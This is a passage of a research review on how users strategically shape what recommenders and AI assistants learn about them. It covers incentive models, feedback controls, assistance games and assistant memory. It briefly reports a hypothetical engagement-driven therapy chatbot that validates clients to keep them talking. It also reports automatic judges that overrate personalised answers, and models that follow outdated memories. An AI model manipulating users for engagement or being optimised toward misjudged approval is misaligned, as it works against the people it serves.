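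*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies a regulator that infers people's profiles from their choices and offers them incentives tailored to those profiles. A person can get better offers by imitating another profile, but has to make choices they don't like, much like the viewer who ignores a comedy to pass for a horror fan. The paper weighs the loss from those choices against the gain from better offers. A recommender would have to make the same comparison to find out which users have a reason to distort their choices.

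None of these papers shows how a recommender can learn varied tastes from consumption alone while making honesty the best choice for patient users. Guaranteeing good results without requiring honesty may be more practical. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) does this for the opposite problem, in which competing platforms may misreport the value of what they offer. Its mechanism uses feedback from what a user actually consumes to limit the user's losses, whether or not the platforms are honest. Part of the possible loss shrinks as feedback accumulates. The rest depends on how much a platform's exaggeration can vary, so a platform that always exaggerates by the same amount does less damage than one that exaggerates by different amounts.

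## Ways to state a taste without consuming

The remedies so far change how a platform uses its record of what people watch and skip. A platform could also give users a second way to tell it what they like, so that a listener could play a song purely for enjoyment and state their tastes separately.

In the cold-start example with majority, mainstream and minority videos, suppose the platform asks each new user which of the three types they want and recommends that type. Users have no reason to lie, because a false answer never brings better recommendations. They also have no reason to skip a video they like, because the platform no longer needs their viewing record to infer their tastes. Minority users then get a total of 2.22, compared with 1.92 when they avoid mainstream videos, and majority users get 2.43, compared with 1.48. The question works only if users expect the platform to act on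 their answers. Otherwise they might answer carelessly, and the platform would be right to ignore their answers.

This platform wants what its users want. A separate channel achieves less on a platform that pursues engagement.

### What an extra click is worth

In the basic model, the calm listener gets 1 from calm music and 0.8 from the distracting singer, and refusing the singer is worthwhile only if the listener looks more than five steps ahead. Shirali then adds a button that the listener can press. Pressing it brings no reward and reduces the listener's payoff by *c*, but the algorithm observes the press. Fans of the singer never press the button, so one press identifies a calm listener.

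Identifying the listener isn't enough to change what the algorithm plays. If the singer holds attention twice as long as calm music, the algorithm gets more engagement by playing the singer unless the listener accepts the singer less than half the time. The listener therefore has to press the button and also accept the singer with a probability just under *L(b)/L(a)*, which is one half here. The algorithm then plays calm music for the rest of the session.

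Compared with a session of only calm music, a user who always accepts the singer still loses 0.2 at every step, or 0.2/(1 − γ) in total, and one who refuses outright still loses 1 once. A user who presses the button and accepts just under half the time loses *r(b) − r(a)L(b)/L(a) + c* once, where *c* is the loss from the click. With *c* = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7.

Pressing the button is better than always accepting if 0.2/(1 − γ) is greater than 0.7, so the listener has to look more than 3.5 steps ahead instead of five. In general, the condition is

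*effective horizon > (r(b) − r(a)L(b)/L(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a)).*

Pressing the button is also better than refusing outright as long as *c* is below *r(a)L(b)/L(a)*, which is 0.4 here. If *c* is higher than that, the listener ignores the button and the threshold is five steps again.

The table keeps the rewards at 1 and 0.8 and varies how gripping the singer is.

| Singer holds attention | Click must cost less than | Horizon must exceed, if the click is free | Horizon must exceed, if the click costs 0.1 |
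|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as long | 0.64 | 1.8 steps | 2.3 steps |
| 2 times as long | 0.40 | 3 steps | 3.5 steps |
| 4 times as long | 0.20 | 4 steps | 4.5 steps |
| 10 times as long | 0.08 | 4.6 steps | 5 steps |

The button helps least with the most gripping content, because the listener has to threaten to refuse nearly all of it anyway. The effort of clicking serves no purpose here, unlike the cost of education in Spence's job market. Fans of the singer don't want calm music, so they wouldn't press the button even if it took no effort.

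If the platform simply acted on the click, the listener could accept the singer's song, press the button and lose 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. They would then need to look only 1.5 steps ahead. The other two of the 3.5 steps are needed because the platform pursues engagement even though the listener has already told it what they want.

The model also assumes that one click is enough to make the algorithm switch. If it took ten clicks, the listener would have to look about 30 steps ahead, compared with about 45 when there is no button and switching takes ten refusals.

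Shirali writes that the button can also help groups large enough to steer the opening recommendation, but the paper's formulas imply the opposite. In the earlier example where calm listeners were 95% of users, they could accept the singer up to 31% of the time and still get calm music first. If they also pressed the button whenever the singer came on, that limit would fall to 24%, because one song would be enough to identify a calm listener and opening with the singer would be less risky for the algorithm. One of the paper's corollaries also contradicts its theorem, because it assumes that short-sighted listeners press the button.

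An engagement-maximising platform has little reason to add the button, since a listener who looks four steps ahead would use it to get calm music instead of accepting the singer every time. Shirali doesn't model the platform's decision to offer the button.

### Feedback and a choice of feeds

Cen and colleagues recommend two such channels to platforms that want users to behave honestly.

The first way is explicit feedback. If the viewer who likes four horror films and one comedy could tell the platform that its recommendations are poor, the platform would learn that none of its three user models fits this person. It can't easily learn this from someone who deliberately imitates one of those models. Cen and colleagues add that giving feedback should take little effort, and that a platform shouldn't ask for it so often that it annoys people.

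The second is a choice of algorithms. Their example is Twitter, which offered personalised, chronological and trending feeds. A choice is especially useful when people want different things at different times. Cen and colleagues describe a YouTube user who likes junk videos in some moods and healthier ones in others. If the platform can model only one of these tastes, the user may do better by using YouTube in only one mood, or by keeping two accounts. With two feeds, the user could get the same benefit by openly choosing between them.

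The viewer in the ten-film example would also gain if they could choose a feed of only horror films. They would get 0.8 per recommendation, slightly more than the 0.78 they get by ignoring the comedy, and they could still watch the comedy elsewhere without affecting the feed.

Cen and colleagues argue that giving users a choice of algorithms guarantees them at least as high a long-run payoff as giving them only one. This is true if the original feed remains available and the user's behaviour in one feed doesn't affect another. But having a choice doesn't make people honest within each feed. Someone who chooses a personalised feed may still skip a song to influence it. A purely chronological feed removes that incentive, though it may contain more posts the user doesn't want.

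### Asking in plain language

Buttons and menus restrict what people can say. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type requests such as "Never recommend me war movies" into an ordinary recommender. Recommenders usually rank items by a weighted sum of predictions, such as how likely the user is to like or comment on each one. CTRL-Rec adds another term:

*score = usual score + w × how well the item fits the request.*

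Suppose a thriller has a usual score of 0.8 and a history documentary has 0.5. The user asks for history, and the documentary scores 0.9 for fit to that request while the thriller scores 0.1. The documentary ranks higher if *w* is above 0.375. Carroll and colleagues combined the two rankings instead of the raw scores in their experiments, because this worked better.

Using a large language model to judge every item for every request would take too much computing. Carroll and colleagues instead used one to judge films against simulated requests, then trained a faster system on the resulting 220,000 examples to imitate its judgements. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, CTRL-Rec increased people's sense of control and satisfaction compared with traditional controls. It did so without reducing engagement, which should interest platforms. But the sample was small, and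 people who rate films as a hobby may be unusually good at describing what they want.

The larger the weight *w*, the more this channel can replace consumption as a way for users to signal their tastes. The usual score still depends on what a user has watched, so if *w* is small, they may still have a reason to skip films they like. Platforms typically choose such weights through A/B tests, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set this one themselves.

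People also have trouble saying what they want. Boutilier and colleagues point out that cognitive biases make stated preferences unreliable even in simple settings, and that no one could state an opinion on every item in a large catalogue. Answering questions also takes effort, which a platform should weigh against the expected improvement in its recommendations. Boutilier and colleagues expect recommenders to keep relying on indirect and incomplete feedback. One compromise is *critiquing*, in which the user responds to a recommendation by asking for something similar but, say, more upbeat.

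In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) created custom feeds for users of Bluesky, a social network. They based each feed on either the user's own written description or an interactive interview that helped the user describe what they wanted by drawing attention to gaps and unusual cases. Participants significantly preferred the feeds based on interviews.

Users may also doubt that the platform is following their instructions. *PILOT* (2025) presents a prototype that lets users inspect their recorded preferences, see how these affected the feed, and pause or undo them. A language model helps users express their requests, but a fixed procedure ranks the posts. The effect of each instruction should therefore be easier to see than in a feed that also keeps learning from behaviour.

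### Whether people would game the new channel

Users might also manipulate a new channel for stating their tastes. Cen and colleagues mention studies of TikTok users who changed how they scrolled after learning that the platform used their scrolling data. In the music-player experiment, people pressed "like" and "dislike" more often when they expected recommendations.

Viewing time isn't really separate from consumption, because people can't change it without changing what they watch. A statement requires no such change, only the effort of making it, so a listener with a guilty pleasure can finish the song and then mark it "not interested".

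The platform's record is then as misleading as if the listener had skipped the song, and the platform may stop recommending it to similar people who would love it. Stating a taste therefore does more to preserve the user's enjoyment than to keep the platform's data accurate.

How often people misstate their tastes probably depends on what the feedback channel lets them say. Someone who likes a song but doesn't want more like it can't express both with a single button. With a text box, or a setting that excludes the song from their taste profile, they wouldn't have to lie. An honest "like" can also be ambiguous because, as Li and colleagues note, people may like a post to show appreciation or to inform the algorithm.

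More expressive controls don't remove every reason to exaggerate. If a platform gives complaints less weight than users want, users might complain about videos they only mildly dislike. They would still lose no enjoyment by doing so.

### What happens when accounts press the button

Several ways to state a taste without consuming already exist. Spotify, for example, lets users exclude playlists and describe what they want to hear. Kaplan and colleagues list the "Not interested" option, a way to refresh TikTok's main feed, and filters that block chosen keywords, but they tested only the first.

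The accounts that used the "Not interested" option watched each cooking video before marking it, so the design is a good test of whether a stated taste can outweigh consumption.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the next 200 |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them within two seconds | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

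The last figure does not differ significantly from the share shown to accounts that had never expressed interest in cooking. It amounts to roughly ten cooking videos per account, so about ten presses reduced the topic more than skipping 32 videos did. If real users get similar results, someone who wants fewer cooking videos doesn't have to give up the ones they enjoy.

The advantage was less consistent across repeated runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Marking videos reduced the topic significantly more than skipping them in 10 of the 15 runs, and the two methods worked about equally well in the other five. The effect of marking also lasted longer. When accounts started watching the topic again, it returned in 5 of 15 runs after marking, compared with 11 after skipping. Some return is reasonable, since a person who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind.

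The results may not hold for long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small changes in how the simulated users behaved also affected the findings. Data obtained under European privacy law suggested that TikTok's recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audits. Tests with automated accounts therefore may not show what the same button does for a person.

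Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, compared more controls. In August 2022, they ran 139 automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics. Each account then used one method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. Clicking "Not interested" on recommended videos worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Watching politically neutral news removed only 38%. Clicking the button takes seconds, so here too, stating a preference took less time and worked better than changing what one watched.

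Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77%. Each account had watched 40 videos and made 40 deletions, so this was close to a full reset. Real users who did the same would also lose the parts of their history that produced good recommendations.

"Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. It almost completely removed the chosen channels, but the accounts still saw the same topic from other channels. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. The percentages are rough because each combination of topic and method had only five accounts with ten homepage recommendations each.

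### How many people use the controls

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, of whom 274 passed all the attention checks. The table compares their answers, weighted to represent American adults on YouTube, with the results from the automated accounts. The usage figures include only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations.

| Control | Unwanted homepage recommendations removed | Knew of it | Had used it for this purpose | Users' rating of its effect, out of 5 |
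|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Deleting from watch history | 77% | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |
| "Dislike" | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |

Almost everyone knew about the least effective button, but 44% had never heard of "Not interested", the most effective one. If people with unwanted recommendations were as likely as everyone else to know about it, a little under half of them had used it to remove such videos. Users gave "Don't recommend channel" the highest rating, perhaps because a missing channel is easier to notice than a topic that has become less common.

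Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use controls such as "See less often", and that these controls are often ineffective when people do use them. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier field study in which Ricks and McCrosky gave volunteers a browser extension that pressed YouTube's buttons for them. The volunteers they surveyed and interviewed generally thought YouTube's controls were ineffective, and said that getting results took sustained time and effort.

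People who actively manage their feeds use these controls. In the interviews by Li and colleagues, 21 of the 34 people had marked posts "Not interested", about as many as had ignored or swiped past posts for the same purpose. Some said the platforms responded slowly or not at all, and two had to mark many posts before similar ones became much rarer. Only three had selected topics they were interested in. Most were therefore correcting the feed one post at a time, after it had shown them something they didn't want.

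## Assistants that learn from the people they help

Buttons and text boxes are additions to a recommender, but an AI assistant such as ChatGPT learns about its users mainly from what they write. Users can tell it what they want, and they can also choose what to tell it to influence its later answers. Researchers have barely studied this strategic behaviour in assistants, but since at least 2016 they have studied a simpler problem in which one person wants a machine to learn their goal. In that problem, both benefit when the person chooses actions for their effect on the machine.

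### Teaching a machine that shares the goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out what someone wants from what they do. The usual methods assume that the person, like a myopic user, ignores the machine watching them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the problem into a game, which many researchers now call an *assistance game*. The human and the machine receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human knows at the start. The machine begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. The rules don't require the human to teach or the machine to learn, but both have a reason to because they share the payoff.

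In the paper's example, a human makes two office supplies and a machine then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine can make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that expects people to choose this way would conclude that θ is below one half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each instead is worth only 1 to the human, but the machine would expect that choice only from someone who values both items equally, so it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the machine's.

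Making two staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 in total. The mixed choice is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.446 to 0.554. Someone acting alone would choose this mix only if θ were exactly one half.

Averaged over all values of θ, this teaching raises the total payoff only from 69 to 69.27, because most people in the example have a clear preference and their ordinary choice shows it well enough. A machine that knew θ from the start would raise the payoff only to 69.28, so teaching achieves nearly all the gain that better information could provide.

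Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person guiding a robot around a grid with good and bad areas. A person acting alone goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A person teaching the robot also visits the other good area. In tests with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. The paper concludes that designers should expect experienced users to teach. Experiments with people have had similar results. In one, described in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a standard algorithm learned more from people who were deliberately showing it something than from people who were just doing the task.

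### When the machine misreads a teacher

A machine may lack information about whether a person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a human *literal* if they only pursue the goal and *pedagogic* if they choose actions to inform the machine. These types correspond to myopic and strategic users. The machine can interpret the human's actions by assuming that the human is either type.

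In the paper's illustration, a person shows a robot a route, and the robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal human does so half the time, and a teaching human always does so to show that it's allowed. Neither walks on grass that is off limits. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to both possibilities and the person keeps to the pavement, a robot that assumes a literal human updates the probability that the grass is allowed to one third, while a robot that assumes a teaching human updates it to zero.

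To illustrate the loss from a wrong assumption, suppose a shortcut across the grass is worth 1 if walking on the grass is allowed and −2 if it isn't, and asking first subtracts 0.1 (these numbers are invented). After seeing the person keep to the pavement, the robot designed for literal behaviour asks, because asking is worth 1/3 − 0.1. The robot designed for teaching behaviour stays off the grass.

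| Human | Robot expects | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 0.50 |
| Teaching | Literal behaviour | 0.45 |
| Literal | Literal behaviour | 0.425 |
| Literal | Teaching | 0.25 |

The robot performs worst when it assumes the human is teaching it but the human isn't. It sees the human walking along the pavement as usual, infers that leaving the pavement is prohibited, and never checks whether that is true.

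Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations come in this order, allowing for ties, in every game with a shared payoff. The proof compares neighbouring rows. No robot does better with a teaching human than the robot that expects teaching, because that robot plays the best response to such a human. A literal-minded robot does at least as well with a teaching human as with a literal one, because the teaching human changes their behaviour only in ways that don't lower the payoff with that robot. With a literal human, the literal-minded robot does at least as well as the robot that expects teaching, because it plays the best response to a literal human.

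They then tested the idea on data that earlier researchers had collected from 60 people guiding a character across a grid. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would earn the learner's points as well as their own. As the theory predicts, a program built to treat routes as teaching did significantly worse with the first group than a program built to take routes literally did with the second. But it also did slightly worse than the literal program with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant.

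Part of the shortfall arose because people taught in different ways. The teaching model described behaviour better than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. Giving the program a model that predicted people's routes more accurately didn't help, because the model that best predicts behaviour isn't always the best for inferring what someone wants. The platform that added a picky viewer to its user models had a similar problem.

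### Why anticipation can hurt when there are many users

A platform that takes behaviour at face value resembles the literal-minded robot. According to Milli and Dragan's ranking, users who anticipate how such a robot learns do no harm. The over-consumption by the 30% minority in the cold-start example fits this ranking.

Haupt and colleagues note that their cold-start model can be framed as an assistance game with many humans. The platform shares its users' objective, as an assistance game requires. Yet when minority users in the three-type example avoided mainstream videos, the average payoff fell from 2.27 to 1.68.

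The proof doesn't cover this case because a naive platform keeps refitting its policy, while the literal-minded robot works out once, from the goals people might really have, how to interpret them. The naive platform ends up with the best policy for tastes that nobody has. If it saw the same avoidance but knew the real tastes, it would recommend mainstream videos to users with blank records, and the average payoff would be 2.15. The misreading therefore causes about four fifths of the loss, and the rest comes from minority users skipping mainstream videos.

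Each minority user also avoids mainstream videos only because the others do. The one-person game has no other users whose choices could trap the person in this way, though the human and the machine can still fail to coordinate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies as if both sides could agree on them beforehand, which they acknowledge is infeasible in reality.

An assistant would avoid the problems that arise in the cold-start model if it learned about each person only from that person and used a fixed method to interpret what it observed. Assistants that remember their users are fairly close to this, unless the company also trains its next model on everybody's behaviour.

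### What assistants learn, and from whom

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all carry information from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's documentation to describe two ways ChatGPT saves information. A user can ask it to remember something, or it can save details that seem useful for later without being asked. Users can review, change and delete what it has saved.

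Assistants save memories far more often without an explicit request than with one. Dash and colleagues analysed 2,050 memory entries from data that 80 users had requested from OpenAI and donated. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request, and only 25 of the 80 users had made one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

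These figures may understate how much people steer what ChatGPT remembers, because Dash and colleagues counted a request only if the message contained words such as "remember" or "note that". They would not count someone who mentions being vegetarian so that ChatGPT will save it, just as a TikTok user's deliberate swipe looks like an ordinary one. The data can't show how often this happens.

*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of the three assistants can switch memory off, delete individual items, or open a conversation that won't contribute to later ones. This last option is called Temporary Chat in ChatGPT and Gemini, and Incognito Chat in Claude. It resembles the private mode that Haupt and colleagues asked TikTok users to imagine. However, people have to choose it at the start, so it doesn't help someone who realises halfway through that they have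 said too much.

Companies can also learn from users collectively. In the standard method, people say which of two answers they prefer, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score *R* that predicts their choices. The usual formula, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out, is

*probability of preferring answer a to answer b = 1/(1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))).*

The company then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. The records that Dash and colleagues studied also list the answers each user rated, and a company could use such data for this training.

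Ratings could mislead a reward model in the way that avoidance misleads a naive platform. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a particular long answer to a brief one. If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the formula scores the long answer about 0.41 higher. If 15 of the 60 instead choose the brief answer because they think the assistant has become too wordy in general, the brief answer scores about 0.20 higher, and the company trains the next model to give everyone the kind of answer that most people like less. This example extrapolates from the recommender models and uses invented numbers. The studies described here do not measure whether people rate assistants this way.

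One rating among millions hardly affects the next model, so a user who thought it through would have little reason to misreport. But a remark saved to memory can affect every later answer that user receives. The cold-start harm requires both a personal reward for distortion and a system that draws conclusions about other people from the distorted data. An assistant that used the same ratings to personalise one user's answers and to train the model for everyone would meet both conditions.

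### Whether the reasons to distort carry over

Users of a recommender benefit from distorting their behavior only if the platform has too little data, models them too coarsely, or pursues something other than their enjoyment. Each of these conditions could also hold for an assistant, but to different degrees.

An assistant usually has plenty of data, since one sentence can reveal more about a person than dozens of plays and skips. In Dash and colleagues' data, the conversations in which ChatGPT saved a memory contained 22,971 messages, about 11 for every memory entry. In the cold-start model, more evidence removes the reason to exaggerate. But each memory entry may rest on a single remark, which isn't averaged with other evidence. The recommender results therefore suggest that users of an assistant have little need to exaggerate a taste but some reason to be careful about what they mention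 in passing.

Stored profiles may also be coarse. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from storing conversations to storing compact summaries of the user, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and can distract the model. Some methods combine a person's whole history into one *embedding*, a list of numbers that the model uses in place of the text. If a profile can represent a software engineer but not a software engineer who wants medical matters explained in plain language, that person may get better medical answers by hiding their job. They would be acting like the viewer who ignored a comedy to pass for a horror fan.

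However, Cen and colleagues made no claims about an assistant's memory. A memory written in ordinary sentences can include exceptions ("plain language for anything medical"), so the comparison seems to fit compressed profiles better than written ones.

The third reason has the most direct support in the literature, though that support is only theoretical. Shirali writes that the model of engagement-maximising algorithms also covers language models that optimise some other measure, such as human approval. The examples given are chatbots with several modes. A student benefits from long conversations with a chatbot in a teaching mode, so the student's interests match those of a company that charges per call. An engineer who wants a quick answer would prefer a shorter exchange. A therapy chatbot might keep clients talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

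Suppose a challenging therapy session is worth 1 to the client and an affirming one is worth 0.8. By the same calculation as for the listener and the distracting singer, refusing affirming sessions is worthwhile only if the client looks more than five sessions ahead. With weekly sessions, that means planning more than a month ahead, which may be hard for someone in distress. These numbers are invented, and Shirali offers no data about chatbots.

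The engineer's problem also depends on how the provider charges. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *GTALIGN* that a provider paid by usage gains from long answers, while one that charges a flat subscription saves money by keeping them short. Under a subscription, the engineer and the provider both want a quick answer, but the student's interests may conflict with the provider's.

In Shirali's model, a client who asks the chatbot to be more challenging wouldn't get this by asking alone, just as the listener who pressed a button also had to be ready to refuse the singer. But developers also train assistants to follow instructions, which the algorithm in the model has no incentive to do. The model therefore fits an assistant only to the extent that training for engagement or approval overrides users' requests.

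### How people adapt to a memory

Most of what researchers know about how people respond to an assistant's memory comes from small privacy studies. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, mainly about ChatGPT. Some withheld certain facts, some disguised what they typed, and some avoided the memory feature altogether. Some opened a new chat to "reset" an assistant that kept following a bad instruction.

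The reset follows from a folk theory of how memory works. Some interviewees thought that memory lasted only as long as a conversation. If so, a new chat would give them a fresh start. Others thought that the company trained the model on their chats, so anything they said might become permanent and reach other people. Several admitted that they didn't know how memory worked, including an AI researcher who had never used it.

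Xu and colleagues asked 146 American users about times they had wanted an AI to forget something, and collected 179 examples. These went well beyond what privacy laws usually treat as sensitive, and included users' low opinions of themselves and conflicts with acquaintances. What people wanted forgotten also depended on context, so a person might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job. Some participants had repeatedly deleted things without being sure they were gone, and others had done nothing because they didn't know what would work. The researchers recruited only people who had had such an experience, so the study can't show how common it is.

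Switching memory off seems to be an unpopular solution. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), only two participants turned it off when they had the option, each for a single task. Another kept it on because they thought the chatbot would do the task worse without it.

Deliberately putting something into an assistant's memory can also be difficult. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers created two ChatGPT accounts, one for an imaginary Democrat and one for an imaginary Republican, and tried to get political views into their memories through conversation. ChatGPT saved support for diversity programmes and gun control at the first mention, but saved a statement about vaccination only on the fourth try. It never saved the Republican's support for gun rights, despite 11 messages expressing it. The researchers tried much harder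 than most people would, and they could check the memory after each attempt. An ordinary user who hinted at a view without checking the memory would have even less idea whether it had been saved.

These studies show that people think about what an assistant remembers, but not that people distort what they say to get better answers later. Someone who hides a job search may be afraid that a colleague will see it, or may not want a company to have the information. The answers about a private mode on TikTok were similarly ambiguous. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of the memories of commercial assistants, calls for a separate study of what people intend when they share personal information for personalisation.

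In an experiment like the one with the music player, researchers could give everyone the same assistant, tell half of them that it will remember the conversation, and compare what the two groups ask and reveal. To separate steering from privacy concerns, they could promise some participants that only the assistant will ever see the memory. People who still held back would probably be thinking about how their words might affect the assistant's later answers.

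### When remembering makes answers worse

People have a reason to hide things from an assistant only if its memory can make answers worse. The best direct evidence on this comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. In that study, 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and recent lives, then compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to the participant's memories and one without. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories.

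| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The more the model personalised, the less people liked the result. Preferences also differed a lot between models. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories (48% to 37%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them (60% to 31%). The researchers chose pairs in which memory had made a large difference to the answer, so the figures don't show how often memory makes answers to everyday requests worse. People were also somewhat inconsistent, as ten of them who judged the same pairs again three days later picked the same side 68% of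 the time.

Automatic judges chose personalised answers much more often than the participants did. Among the comparisons with a clear preference, participants chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, a language model acting as judge 67%, and a ready-made reward model 81%. A company that trained its assistant on such scores would push it to use memories more than people want. The assistant would then be optimised for something other than its users' satisfaction, even if the company wasn't trying to keep them talking. The paper doesn't test this, since it only predicts preferences and doesn't train an assistant.

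*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that models may treat an old preference as the user's current goal, or let an outdated memory influence an answer even after identifying the newer one that replaced it. In one case, a model recommended an option called Atlas while identifying its rival, Boreal, as the one with better numbers. A user who has seen this happen might well avoid mentioning casual preferences.

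The opposite error, failing to apply what users have already said, gives them a reason to repeat themselves. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four ways of storing what users had told a personal agent about how it should interact with them. All four stored the user's objection, but only the one that kept memories in files presented it to the agent when it was relevant. With the other three, the agent could repeat something the user had clearly said they didn't want.

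### Asking, explaining and editing

Unlike the recommender in the cold-start model, an assistant can resolve some doubts by asking. In the grass example, a question was worth asking as long as the penalty for asking was less than one third, and it kept the literal-minded robot from missing a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues describe a conversation as a game in which the user asks a vague or a detailed question and the assistant answers directly or asks for clarification. A vague question followed by a direct answer is an equilibrium that gives each side a payoff of 1, while the best outcome gives each side 3. It is the assistant that accepts a short-term loss to get there, by first asking a clarifying question that lowers its own payoff from 1 to 0 but encourages the user to give more detail.

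Questions take up the user's time, however, and Zhu and colleagues observe that models often ask for clarification when a request is already clear. A question also helps only if the user wants to answer it truthfully, and someone who is hiding a job search won't reveal it when asked.

Users can also explain their requests to an assistant. A listener who plays a song for a child's party can't easily tell a music recommender why, but a person can tell an assistant that a question is for a friend, or that they want a joke this time and serious answers in general. They then don't have to forgo a request to keep it from being mistaken for a lasting preference. This helps only if the assistant uses the explanation later, which is uncertain because assistants sometimes fail to save or retrieve such statements.

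Finally, people can read and correct some memories. The viewer in the ten-film example had to guess that one comedy would change how the platform classified them, but a user who can see a mistaken entry can delete it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends showing where each entry came from and separating what users said from what the system inferred. That would help people correct an inference without behaving differently for weeks.

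Editing entries one at a time takes effort, so Xu and colleagues built a prototype called FENCE that applies standing rules. Users choose from 15 categories, such as health or finances, and the system keeps any conversation that touches on the chosen ones out of memory, though it still uses the information during the current conversation. This resembles a platform's promise to ignore what people do with mainstream videos, except that users choose what is ignored. Fifteen people who tried FENCE for a task in a one-hour session found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. The study used invented scenarios based on the participants' experiences, so it doesn't show whether such rules would make people speak more freely.

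Users can read and edit an assistant's memory most easily when it consists of sentences, because nobody can read an embedding and notice that it overstates their interest in cooking. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion has to remain meaningful even after a system has absorbed a memory into a learned skill or the model's parameters. Otherwise, a user might delete the sentence and still get answers shaped by it, and would again have to influence the assistant by choosing what to say to it.
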